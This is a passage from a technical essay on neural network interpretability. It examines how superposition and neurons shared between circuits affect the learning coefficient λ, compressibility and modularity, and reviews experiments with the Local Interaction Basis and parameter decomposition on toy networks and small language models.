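The first ten unnecessary neurons add at most 10 each to the effective complexity, and the next ten add at most 5 each. An unnecessary neuron does nothing if its outgoing weights are zero, and its incoming weights can then take any value. Near the point where both sets of weights are zero, the function depends on them only through products of incoming and outgoing weights. There are 100 simple products, one for each combination of an input and an output. Once the extra neurons have enough weights to change all 100 independently, additional weights matter only through higher-order products, which add less to the effective complexity.

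This agrees with the experiments of Matveev and colleagues, in which neurons beyond the width of the teacher network added few required directions. Lakkapragada mentions a more extreme case in a footnote, without giving data, in which a wide ReLU network that had memorised a sine-wave task had a lower estimated λ than a small linear model that had learned the general rule.

Kurumadani's result doesn't cover ReLU networks. It also doesn't apply directly to superposition, because it assumes that the network has at least as many neurons as its function needs, and a network that computes in superposition has fewer.

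### The same circuits on shared or separate neurons

Apollo Research's description-length argument suggests that the complexities of whole circuits add up, however the circuits share neurons. The 500 circuits in the example network together have 8,000 weights per layer. If all of these weights matter, they contribute about 4,000 per layer to λ, the same as they would if the circuits used separate neurons.

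But the network also has to keep separate circuits unconnected. Its weight matrix has a million entries, and if all of them matter, λ is 500,000 per layer. The true value is between 4,000 and 500,000, depending on how many of the absent connections the network must hold near zero.

Suppose a weight connects a neuron in circuit A to a neuron in circuit B. If A and B are never active together, a small change to this weight adds noise to B's neurons only while B is inactive. The flat part of the ReLU removes that noise, so the weight adds nothing to λ. If A and B are sometimes active together, however rarely, the change affects B's output on those inputs, and the weight counts in full towards λ.

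On separate neurons, the same 500 circuits need 2,000 neurons and four million weights per layer. On shared neurons, each weight serves many pairs of circuits, so few individual weights can vary freely, but combinations of weights can. Both cases impose one condition for each pair of circuit neurons that are ever active together. If these conditions are independent, each fixes one parameter, up to the number of weights in the network. This gives rough values of λ per layer.

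| Pairs of circuits that are ever active together | 500 circuits on 2,000 separate neurons | 500 circuits on 1,000 shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 per cent | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 per cent | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |

By this count, sharing neurons doesn't change the learning coefficient λ when few pairs of circuits are active together, and lowers it when most pairs are. The count assumes that the ReLU blocks any leaks into idle circuits. If leaks get through, as in the hexagon, changes in the overlaps affect the loss even when only one circuit is active, and sharing raises λ.

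The two layouts are also equally sensitive to small errors in all their weights at once. Suppose two circuits are active and every weight in one matrix changes by a random amount of typical size δ. With separate neurons, eight neurons are on in each layer, so each one receives eight random errors and has a squared error of 8δ², for a total of 64δ². With shared neurons, 40 are on, so each copy of a circuit neuron has a squared error of 40δ². Averaging over its five copies reduces this to 8δ², and the total over the eight circuit neurons is again 64δ². At a cutoff of 0.0001, δ can be at most about 0.00125 in either layout.

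A network's unused weights can interfere with its computation. Bushnaq ran into this difficulty when he tried to prove that learning in neural networks resembles learning over computer programs. According to a footnote in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), it is hard to build a network whose unused parameters can take any value without interfering with the computation. Programs don't have this problem, because anything after the last instruction can be junk.

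### Many ways to share

Superposition also increases the number of equivalent solutions. A circuit with its own neurons can only use neurons that no other circuit uses, but a circuit that shares neurons can use almost any combination of them, as the random allocations in Apollo Research's construction show.

A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold 250 circuits of width four on either separate or shared neurons. The neurons form four groups of 250, and each circuit has the same positions in every group. On separate neurons, each circuit gets one position, so there are 250! possible layouts, or about 2^1,640. On shared neurons with five copies, each circuit gets five of the 250 positions, which gives 7.8 billion choices per circuit. About 2^8,070 layouts remain even after excluding those in which two circuits have more than one position in common.

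Each layout occupies its own region of parameter space. If M such regions have the same shape, their total volume is M times the volume of one. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the volume law in full as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where m is the multiplicity and c is a constant. The number of layouts multiplies c and leaves λ unchanged. A measurement of λ around one trained network wouldn't show it at all.

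The constant can still matter for Bayesian learning with a finite amount of data. In this example, sharing multiplies the number of layouts by about 2^6,430, which lowers the free energy by about 4,460. This offsets an increase in λ of about 320 per layer after a million data points, or about 215 after a billion. If sharing raises λ by less than this, solutions in superposition could still have more total probability under Bayesian learning.

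*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a more general reason to look beyond the exponent. Comparing quite different networks, such as ones that generalise well and ones that generalise badly, requires the volume itself. The paper's method estimates this volume around a trained network from a small number of samples. The estimate would capture differences in c between individual solutions, but the number of layouts would need a separate count.

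### Measuring complexity by compression

Estimating λ takes a lot of computation, and the estimates can be biased. Urdshals and colleagues propose compressibility as an independent check. In their theory, a sender transmits a two-part message that describes a model and then the data encoded using that model. Models that occupy more of parameter space get shorter descriptions. With n data points, the message is longer than the ideal one by about λ log n, so a more degenerate solution, which has a lower λ, gives a shorter message.

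A practical version is to round the weights. If a network has N parameters and the loss may rise by ε, each weight needs about

(λ/N) · log₂(1/ε) bits

For the toy model with 18 parameters and a cutoff of 0.0001, this comes to about 93 bits in total for the pentagon and 113 for the hexagon. Representing the sixth feature therefore takes about 20 more bits. These figures exclude the constant c.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the open Pythia language models, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ over a range of training checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98).

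This is encouraging but not conclusive. They chose the range of checkpoints for each fit, and both quantities generally rise during training, so some correlation would appear even if neither measured the other. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a looser relationship, and deleting attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

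Rounding may be a poor guide to λ in networks made of sparse circuits. Zero is a permitted value, so rounding leaves a connection that is exactly zero unchanged, however sensitive the network is to changes in it. At most about 200,000 of the million entries in each of the example network's matrices are nonzero, so the network could look very compressible even if λ were close to its upper limit of 500,000.

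Descriptions in other terms can be shorter still. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* studies a network with 50 neurons that computes the ReLU of 100 features. A code that records which neurons each feature uses, together with three numbers, reproduces most of the network's performance. If the code only marks each neuron as used or unused for each feature, it takes at most 5,000 bits. This doesn't make λ small, because thousands of weights may have to stay close to the values that the code and the three numbers prescribe. An earlier analysis, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), argues that the original form of this model probably doesn't compute in superposition, so the result may depend on the change to $L^4$ loss.

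*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the term "effective degrees of freedom" differently, to mean the number of neurons a layer would need to transmit its features without loss, which is a property of the activations. In the toy model, going from five features to six raises the number of parameters that matter from 14 to 17, while the hidden layer still has two dimensions.

No study seems to have estimated λ for a network that computes in superposition rather than only storing features in it. The hand-coded rotation network would be a natural first test because the same circuits could also run on separate neurons in a wider network.

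### Complexity on unfamiliar inputs

All these versions of λ average the loss over the training data, so rare interference looks harmless. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* derives a bound on prediction error that doesn't rely on this average. The total error of Bayesian learning is at most the error of any chosen solution, plus a tolerance for each prediction, plus the number of bits needed to specify that solution in parameter space. This holds even if new inputs come from a different source than the training data. However, the volume that sets the number of bits includes only parameter settings whose outputs stay close to the chosen solution's on every possible input.

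Under this definition, the leak between neighbouring circuits that share neurons matters even if the circuits are rarely active together, because it has its full strength on the few inputs where they are. A change in one circuit's spare activation can therefore fall outside the permitted volume even if it barely affects the average loss, so specifying the solution takes more bits.

*From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether this volume shrinks in proportion to a simple power of the tolerance, as the ordinary volume does. If it does, Bushnaq expects the new coefficient to be at least as large as λ, because a solution that works on all inputs also works on the training data. How much larger it is for a network in superposition would depend on how often circuits that were rarely active together in training are active together on new inputs, and on how much error is allowed on those inputs.

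## When do trained networks share neurons instead of separating them?

Whether sharing neurons makes a solution more complex matters only if training produces solutions that share them. In experiments on small networks it often does, mainly when a layer has more features than dimensions and those features rarely occur together. The estimates above assume that interference between circuits is small and random, which is true in some of these experiments but not in others.

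### Sparsity and importance

In the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were present and how important each one was, where importance is a number that multiplies the feature's squared error in the loss. One model had 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last counted about a thousandth as much as the first. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Without a ReLU on the output, the network never stored features in overlapping directions, however rare they were.

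The trade-off can be worked out exactly for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the second is I times as important as the first. The network can use its dimension for the first feature and always output the second's average value. This costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Or it can store the two in opposite directions. The ReLU then recovers either feature exactly when it is alone, but when both are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. This costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when

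I > 2p/(4 − 5p)

| How often each feature is present | Importance the second feature needs |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent of inputs | 0.67 |
| 10 per cent | 0.06 |
| 1 per cent | 0.005 |

Dropping a feature increases the loss every time the feature appears, so the average increase is roughly proportional to p, the probability that it appears. Sharing neurons between two features increases the loss only when both appear, so the average increase is proportional to p². Networks therefore share neurons between rare features even when one matters far less than the other.

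Interference in this example is large and systematic, because opposite directions overlap as much as two directions can. The network tolerates this only because the ReLU removes negative signals. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

### Layers with thousands of features

Interference looks more like random noise in larger layers. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were present in each input. Networks with narrow layers gave one group of features vectors of similar length and the rest vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider layers represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them.

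This happens because dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while the cost of representing it falls as the layer gets wider and interference shrinks. With E features active on average out of n, Guo and colleagues find that the critical width grows as

E log(n/E)

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the critical width is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Above it, the loss grows roughly with the square of that number and falls in inverse proportion to the width. When some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first and gives them longer vectors. It then needs a wider layer to represent every feature, but its loss is lower.

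At every reported width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Even when it dropped most features, it did not give the remaining ones perpendicular directions.

Guo and colleagues modelled the interference on each feature as normally distributed noise, and the predicted loss closely followed the trained networks' loss. This supports treating interference as random when a layer holds many independent features. Interference is stronger in narrower networks. Features in this model have an average strength of 1 when present, and the formula gives a typical interference of about 0.24 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.5 at a width of 265, which is near the critical width.

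### When there are enough neurons to separate

Networks can also mix features in the same neurons when they have neurons to spare. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied linear networks that store several variables and must reproduce them exactly. The neurons can't have negative activity, and the network minimises the sum of its squared activities and weights. Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact condition under which every neuron in the best solution encodes only one variable.

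Trained networks share neurons mainly when the variables can't all reach their extreme values at the same time. Take two uncorrelated variables that each average 0 and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. When the two designs are compared, everything but the squared biases cancels, and two separate neurons have a total of 1² + 1² = 2. A neuron that encodes the sum of both variables needs a bias of 2 if both can reach −1 on the same input, and its squared bias is 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the bias is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so the shared neuron has the lower total.

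A single data point can therefore change whether the best solution is modular. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset whose best solution was modular, removed one point, and obtained a solution with mixed neurons. In their tests, a standard measure of statistical dependence between the variables didn't predict which datasets gave modular solutions.

The pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied there. When the two answers were independent, the neurons separated them. Removing the corner combinations from the data caused mixing, but removing the diagonal did not. The neurons separated the answers only when training also penalised large activities and weights and kept activities nonnegative.

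Suppose two sparse features are 1 when present and 0 when absent, each appears on a fraction p of inputs, and both appear together on a fraction q. A neuron that adds them needs no bias, and its average squared activity is 2p + 2q. Two separate neurons have a total of 2p. Sharing a neuron adds 2q, which is zero if the features never appear together. If average squared activity is the only consideration, a network with enough neurons should separate any two sparse features that sometimes appear together.

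Training can therefore separate features for a reason unrelated to degeneracy. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights similar to the one Dorrell and colleagues use. If such a network is modular, the penalty could explain why without the argument from singular learning theory.

### Features that occur together

Most toy models of superposition use independent features, but words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained Elhage and colleagues' model on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, appeared in a stretch of text. They found that interference between correlated features can help the network reconstruct its input.

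The simplest case is two words that always appear together. A network can store both in one dimension by giving each a weight of about 0.71. Each word's own signal then has a strength of 0.71² = 0.5, and interference from the other word adds the remaining 0.5. Both outputs are exactly right without a ReLU, whether the words are present or absent. In the trained network, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas" in this way.

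Training can produce both kinds of interference, depending on how many hidden dimensions the layer has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

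Weight decay also favours constructive interference. If a ReLU has to filter the interference, each feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared weights for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. If the network instead stores the data's main patterns of variation in 1,000 dimensions, the squared weights add up to about 1,000. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments on text, related words formed clear clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a layer of 800. Adding weight decay brought the clusters back in the wider layer.

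These results weaken the case for treating leaks between circuits as negligible. That case relied on circuits rarely being active together, but here the overlap is greatest between features that often appear together. This overlap also helps the network, so it is better to count it as a real connection between the parts that use those features. For example, changing December's direction would change the output for Christmas on many inputs. Some of the interference is still harmful, and the ReLU removes some of it.

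### Many arrangements that work about equally well

When features are independent, the network may have no single best arrangement of them. An informal analysis from January 2026 compares superposition to frustration in physics, where the conditions that would minimize a system's energy can't all be met at once. In superposition, perpendicular directions are best for each pair of features, but not every pair can be perpendicular. The standard example of frustration is three magnets in a triangle, each pointing up or down, where each pair has the lowest energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do so, and six of the eight possible arrangements achieve this. A large triangular lattice of such magnets has an enormous number of equally good arrangements.

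The networks in this analysis had one hidden layer and were trained to remove random noise from inputs with two or three active features. When there were more hidden neurons than features, the trained weights took only a few distinct values. With 1,024 hidden neurons for 3,072 features, the weights still formed clusters, but they were irregularly spread within each cluster. The weights from the features to the neurons were close to zero or to two large values of opposite sign. A simplified theory predicts that almost any random assignment of features to these clusters does nearly as well as the best one.

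The theory also explains why weights spread around their cluster's centre. The assignment is random, so some features overlap more than others, and each weight shifts slightly to compensate. The interference varies randomly between trained networks but is fixed once training ends. The theory predicts normally distributed shifts, which the observed shifts only partly match. The theory also relies on an unusual activation function, and a run with a more standard activation and loss gave a less regular pattern.

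This supports the assumption that interference is random, but it doesn't lower the learning coefficient λ. Each assignment usually has only one minimum of the loss, so the many solutions add total volume but no free directions. The same is true of the different circuit layouts in the example network.

### Networks trained to compute

All of these networks either store features or clean them up, but the circuits in the modularity argument also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example of this in 2022, when they trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. Computing one absolute value on its own takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. When the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one pattern it learned, in which some of the interference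 is negative and a ReLU on the output removes it.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of sparse yes-or-no inputs, a task that Hänni and colleagues had studied in theory. The network had one layer of ReLU neurons, too few to give each pair its own. An earlier account of this work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, reports that the network learned a circuit in which every neuron is useful for computing every output, unlike the sparse circuit that Hänni and colleagues built by hand.

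The learned input weights take roughly two values. In a simplified circuit of this type, each of 1,000 neurons reads every feature with a weight of +1 or −1, chosen at random. The read-off for A AND B compares the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign with the other neurons, as in the random layer that Hänni and colleagues analysed. Here, the comparison is the difference between the two groups' average outputs.

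If only A and B are present, half of the same-sign neurons receive an input of 2 and the other half receive −2, so same-sign neurons average 1 after the ReLU. Opposite-sign neurons receive 0, so the read-off is 1. If only A is present, both groups average 0.5 and the read-off is 0. The read-off for a pair that includes an absent feature is also 0 on average, with a typical error of about 0.05 because the weights are random.

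The sparse circuit with 1,000 neurons described earlier uses only about ten neurons for each pair, while this circuit averages over all of them. But the read-off for a true pair weakens as more features become active, falling from 1 to 0.5 with three or four active features and to about 0.27 with ten.

Interference in this circuit is fairly small and behaves like random noise, but the circuit isn't modular at all. The same neurons compute every AND, so changing one neuron's weights affects every output. The constructions that support the modularity argument avoid this by giving each circuit only a few neurons.

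Other trained networks do use smaller groups of neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found that in several small networks trained by gradient descent, each feature had its own code (the pattern of neurons it used) and these codes overlapped. The paper reads the codes directly from the weights, without running the networks on any data, and uses them to explain what the networks compute.

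### A disputed example

Another apparent case of computation in superposition turned out to have a different explanation. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Computing 50 of these perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give a loss of about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all inputs alike.

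*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to the residual stream, which carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. The model represented the 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so each input also picked up about 3 per cent of every other input's signal. To get a low loss, the neurons had to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs, and they could do part of both at once.

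The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed from the task, and it grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point. A network trained with the mixing and then trained further without it did no better than computing half the functions. Its neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which the mixing was strongest. A network derived directly from the mixing, without any training, also had a loss below 0.083. The low loss therefore came from fitting an accidental feature of the task, not from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

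*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power, an idea from Bushnaq. Suppose a network can either compute half the functions perfectly and make errors of size 1 on the rest, or make errors of size 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring half the functions. The average fourth power is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so the new loss favours sharing neurons among all the functions.

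When trained with squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried also led it to share neurons. Each input activated five to seven of the 50 neurons, so each neuron responded to about a dozen inputs. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the input, the researchers moved the activity that one input produced to the neurons that another input uses. The network's largest output was then always the one for the second input.

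The trained network also makes all of its outputs smaller than they should be. When an input is present, its signal leaks through shared neurons into the outputs for the many absent inputs. Smaller outputs reduce this leakage but make the network somewhat less accurate on the inputs that are present. The interference is therefore large enough to change what the network computes, even though the network spreads it evenly.

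The short description of this network mentioned earlier, its code plus three numbers, gives a loss 1.13 times the trained network's. Codes generated at random and then adjusted to reduce overlap did about as well, so the exact choice of neurons doesn't matter much. This agrees with the frustration analysis, in which many random assignments perform almost equally well.

### Noise in the inputs

Training therefore produces dense circuits in some cases and sparse ones in others. Noise may explain the difference, since the circuits in Linsefors's preliminary experiment used few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs.

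The simplified AND circuit shows why noise would matter. Suppose each of its 1,000 inputs carries a random error of about 0.1, as inputs from an earlier layer in superposition might. A neuron that reads all 1,000 inputs receives a total error of about 3.2, more than the signal of 2 from a pair of active features. The read-off for the true pair falls from 1 to about 0.24, and the typical error on the other pairs rises from 0.05 to about 0.13. A neuron that reads only ten inputs receives a total error of about 0.32.

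A network with one layer and clean inputs can use dense circuits because it doesn't have this problem. The fourth-power loss may favour sparse circuits for a similar reason, since it penalises the occasional large errors when several features collide. Both results suggest that networks confine circuits to a few neurons when large errors are harmful, but nobody has tested the two pressures together.

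Depth should have the same effect as added noise, though it is still unknown whether networks with several layers learn sparse circuits. There is newer evidence that language models correct errors than the GPT-2 Small experiment Hänni and colleagues cite. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the models' activations and found error correction specific to individual features.

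## Can weakly interacting parts be found in trained networks that share neurons?

In a toy network, researchers know the task and can check which neurons each circuit uses. Nobody knows the full list of circuits in a language model, so researchers looking for weakly interacting parts must first decide what counts as a part. A part could be a direction in a layer's activations or a component of the weights.

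### Directions in the activations

Apollo Research developed the Local Interaction Basis in 2024 to test the ideas behind the modularity argument in practice. It is a new set of coordinates for each layer, chosen to leave out degenerate directions and to make each remaining direction interact with as few others as possible.

The calculation runs backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It removes directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then uses the Jacobian from this layer to the following one, computed on every data point, to rotate the coordinates so that they line up with the directions that most affect the following layer. It removes directions with almost no effect. If the activations of 100 neurons span 90 dimensions,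 and ten of these have almost no effect on the following layer, 80 directions remain.

These deletions remove the freedom due to dependent activations and Jacobians, but not the freedom due to synchronised neurons.

Rotating and rescaling can't create extra dimensions, so they can't separate features in superposition, which outnumber the layer's dimensions. In the pentagon from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the directions of any two features span the whole plane. A coordinate that doesn't respond to two of the features therefore responds to none of the five, so every useful coordinate responds to at least four. In general, if every set of D feature directions is independent, a useful coordinate in D dimensions responds to all but at most D − 1 features. With 300 such features in 100 dimensions, each useful coordinate responds to at least 201. The example network with 500 circuits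 is less extreme, since each neuron serves only ten of them, but no rotation can separate its circuits completely either.

Apollo Research measured the strength of each link between directions in neighbouring layers as the root mean square, over the data, of the earlier direction's contribution to the later one. It then removed as many of the weakest links as it could without hurting the network's performance. A clustering algorithm grouped the directions into modules, weighting each link by the logarithm of its strength relative to the weakest link that had to be kept. The modularity argument's link-cost formula uses the same kind of logarithm.

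### From toy networks to GPT-2

The first test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Such networks usually represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies, and the parts that handle different frequencies should barely interact. Over five training runs, PCA kept about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the output, while the Local Interaction Basis kept three. The Local Interaction Basis needed fewer links than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but in only three across the layer of neurons. The clustering mostly separated the frequencies in one network. Apollo Research had picked that network because it was the simplest, and had tuned the algorithm for it. The modules were less clear in the others.

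Results were better on small networks that classify images into ten categories. These had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and were about 47 per cent accurate. Keeping 25 links between each pair of layers was enough to hold accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's, though the two hidden layers alone have about 3,600 possible links. The new basis always needed fewer links than PCA. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. In one network, setting the activation along this direction to the correct value for each image raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent.

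The method worked much less well on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 85 million parameters. A word's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four directions, but most of the others had no clear meaning. In both bases, Apollo Research could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the links while raising the loss by less than 0.1, an increase it considers relatively large. In a layer with 768 directions on each side, each direction would still have 38 to 154 links on average. Apollo Research found no evidence of modules in the interaction graphs of either language model it tested.

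In the other model, TinyStories-1M, which has a million parameters, the new basis gave consistently sparser links than PCA in the attention and neuron layers. The difference could be due to the model's size or the amount of data, because Apollo Research used about 20 times as much text to compute its Jacobians.

The failure on GPT-2 may mean that the model has no weakly interacting modules, or that it has modules in superposition that no basis of this kind could separate. Apollo Research suspects that limiting the number of directions was the mistake, but its experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

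### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit by splitting the weights instead of the activations, so circuits that share neurons can still be separate components.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It represents a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, each as long as the full list of parameters. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the vectors are trained so that they add up to the original network, only a few are active on each input, and each is simple. The method estimates how much each vector contributes to the output and treats the highest-scoring ones as active.

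The method has serious practical problems. Each component takes as much memory to store as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the method found the known circuits in the toy models only within a very narrow range of training settings, and that it relies on estimates of each component's contribution.

The stochastic method replaces the full-length vectors with rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. A full component can combine several subcomponents from different layers. A second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If the importance is 0, scaling the subcomponent by any factor between 0 and 1 should leave the output unchanged. Training tests this with randomly chosen factors.

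The first tests of both methods used toy networks, including Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition. Parameter decomposition recovered that model's separate weight columns, which shows that it can handle overlapping features, but not that it can separate circuits that overlap in their weights. The tests also used the disputed network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, which isn't a clear test of computation in superposition either.

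*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* offers a better test, because its version of that network does share neurons between all the functions. The researchers plan to use this network as a known solution for testing parameter decomposition. A toy model in the original attribution-based paper tests a different difficulty, representations spread over several layers.

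### A decomposed language model

By 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* had applied the stochastic method to a small transformer that repeats earlier patterns and to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* scaled up a modified version of the method. The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the word embeddings. They then decomposed the model's 24 weight matrices other than the embeddings. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses five losses.

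| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when unimportant subcomponents shrink by random amounts |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging amounts |
| Importance minimality | Many subcomponents being important on one input |
| Frequency minimality | The same subcomponent being important on many inputs |
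| Leftover size | Any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights |

The frequency loss addresses a problem that superposition creates. When circuits share neurons, the weights of several can add up to a single rank-one matrix. In a toy construction that the researchers cite, 64 circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and the weights of each group of eight add up to one such matrix. If only one circuit is active at a time, the importance loss is the same whether a group stays together or is split into eight.

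The frequency loss multiplies the number of times a subcomponent is important by the base-2 logarithm of that number. A subcomponent that is important 1,000 times has a loss of about 9,970. If two subcomponents are each important for a different half of those times, their combined loss is about 8,970, so training favours the split. If both were important all 1,000 times, splitting would double the loss.

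The decomposition has 9,972 active subcomponents out of 38,912 available. On average, 205 of the active ones, or about 2 per cent, were important for each word or word fragment in the text. The smaller side of every matrix is 768, so the 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 18,432, about twice the number of active subcomponents. The decomposition therefore doesn't show more weight components than dimensions overall, though it may in some individual matrices. This is consistent with Bushnaq's doubt that current models come near the limit of one circuit per weight.

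### How separate are the components?

The reconstruction losses require the output to stay almost the same throughout a region of parameter space in which all the unimportant subcomponents can shrink together. This is close to requiring many free directions that don't interact. But a free direction must leave the output unchanged on all inputs, and the set of unimportant subcomponents changes from one input to the next. A network could therefore divide perfectly into components that are each needed on a few inputs and still have no free directions.

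The results are mixed even by the looser standard. The researchers compared the losses of several versions of the decomposed model, and for each version worked out what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
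| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss by about 0.2, so together they still matter. The increase could come from interference that the model has learned to compensate for, from real but weak contributions, or from errors in the decomposition.

An optimiser that searches for harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can do much more damage. The divergence between the outputs of the altered and original models was 0.83 with 20 search steps, 3.8 with 80 and 40 with 320.

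Superposition alone could explain part of this. In the example network, an active circuit receives an error of about 0.04 from each of about ten idle circuits. The errors have random signs, so they partly cancel and total about 0.13. An optimiser could remove the circuits with negative errors, leaving about five errors of 0.04, or 0.2 in total. The effect grows with the number of circuits. With 1,000 idle circuits, removing those with negative errors would raise the total from about 32 times the size of one error to about 500 times.

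A decomposition that survived every possible combination of removals would therefore have to treat idle circuits as important. To avoid this, the researchers made the optimiser use the same removals for all 128 text sequences in a test batch, so that it couldn't adapt to the noise on each sequence separately. The measured divergence was still large, and they suspect that a better decomposition would be substantially more robust. How much robustness to require is still an open question.

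### A direct measure of interaction

The paper also includes a preliminary measure of how strongly subcomponents interact at the neurons. For two subcomponents in the same matrix, the measure is the overlap of their weights on neurons multiplied by the overlap of their activity on the data. Each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

In the example network, two neighbouring circuits share one of the five copies of a neuron, so the weight overlap is 0.2. When one is active, the other is active about one time in 499. The interaction is therefore about 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004.

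In the first layer of the language model, most pairs of subcomponents scored far below 1. Many of the exceptions were between subcomponents of the same larger component, and many of the rest involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost everything. We would expect this pattern if the layer had weakly interacting modules plus a few dense circuits. The second layer had many more interactions, but the researchers think the decomposition may have gone wrong there. It had only 848 active subcomponents, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers.

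This is the best available evidence that a trained language model has weakly interacting parts, but the decomposition method is biased towards finding them. Its reconstruction losses favour subcomponents that interact little, because strongly interacting ones are hard to remove in every combination without worsening the reconstruction. A comparison with a network whose weights had no such structure would show how much of the pattern comes from the method.

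The measure also can't detect the largest source of error in the circuit constructions, which is noise that travels through idle circuits, because it counts activity only when a subcomponent is important. It doesn't measure the effect on the output either.

The measure also doesn't translate directly into lost degeneracy. Suppose two circuits with a weight overlap of 0.2 are always active together. The measure is 0.2 whether they are active on every input or on one input in 250. But at a cutoff of 0.0001, the link removes 0.65γ̃ of degeneracy in the first case and only 0.05γ̃ in the second, where γ̃ is the degeneracy that a link of strength 1 would remove.

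### Larger models and single matrices

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai extended parameter decomposition to larger models by decomposing one weight matrix at a time. They tested one matrix each in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, the last of which has about eight billion parameters. Their method links each rank-one component to a feature in the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's.

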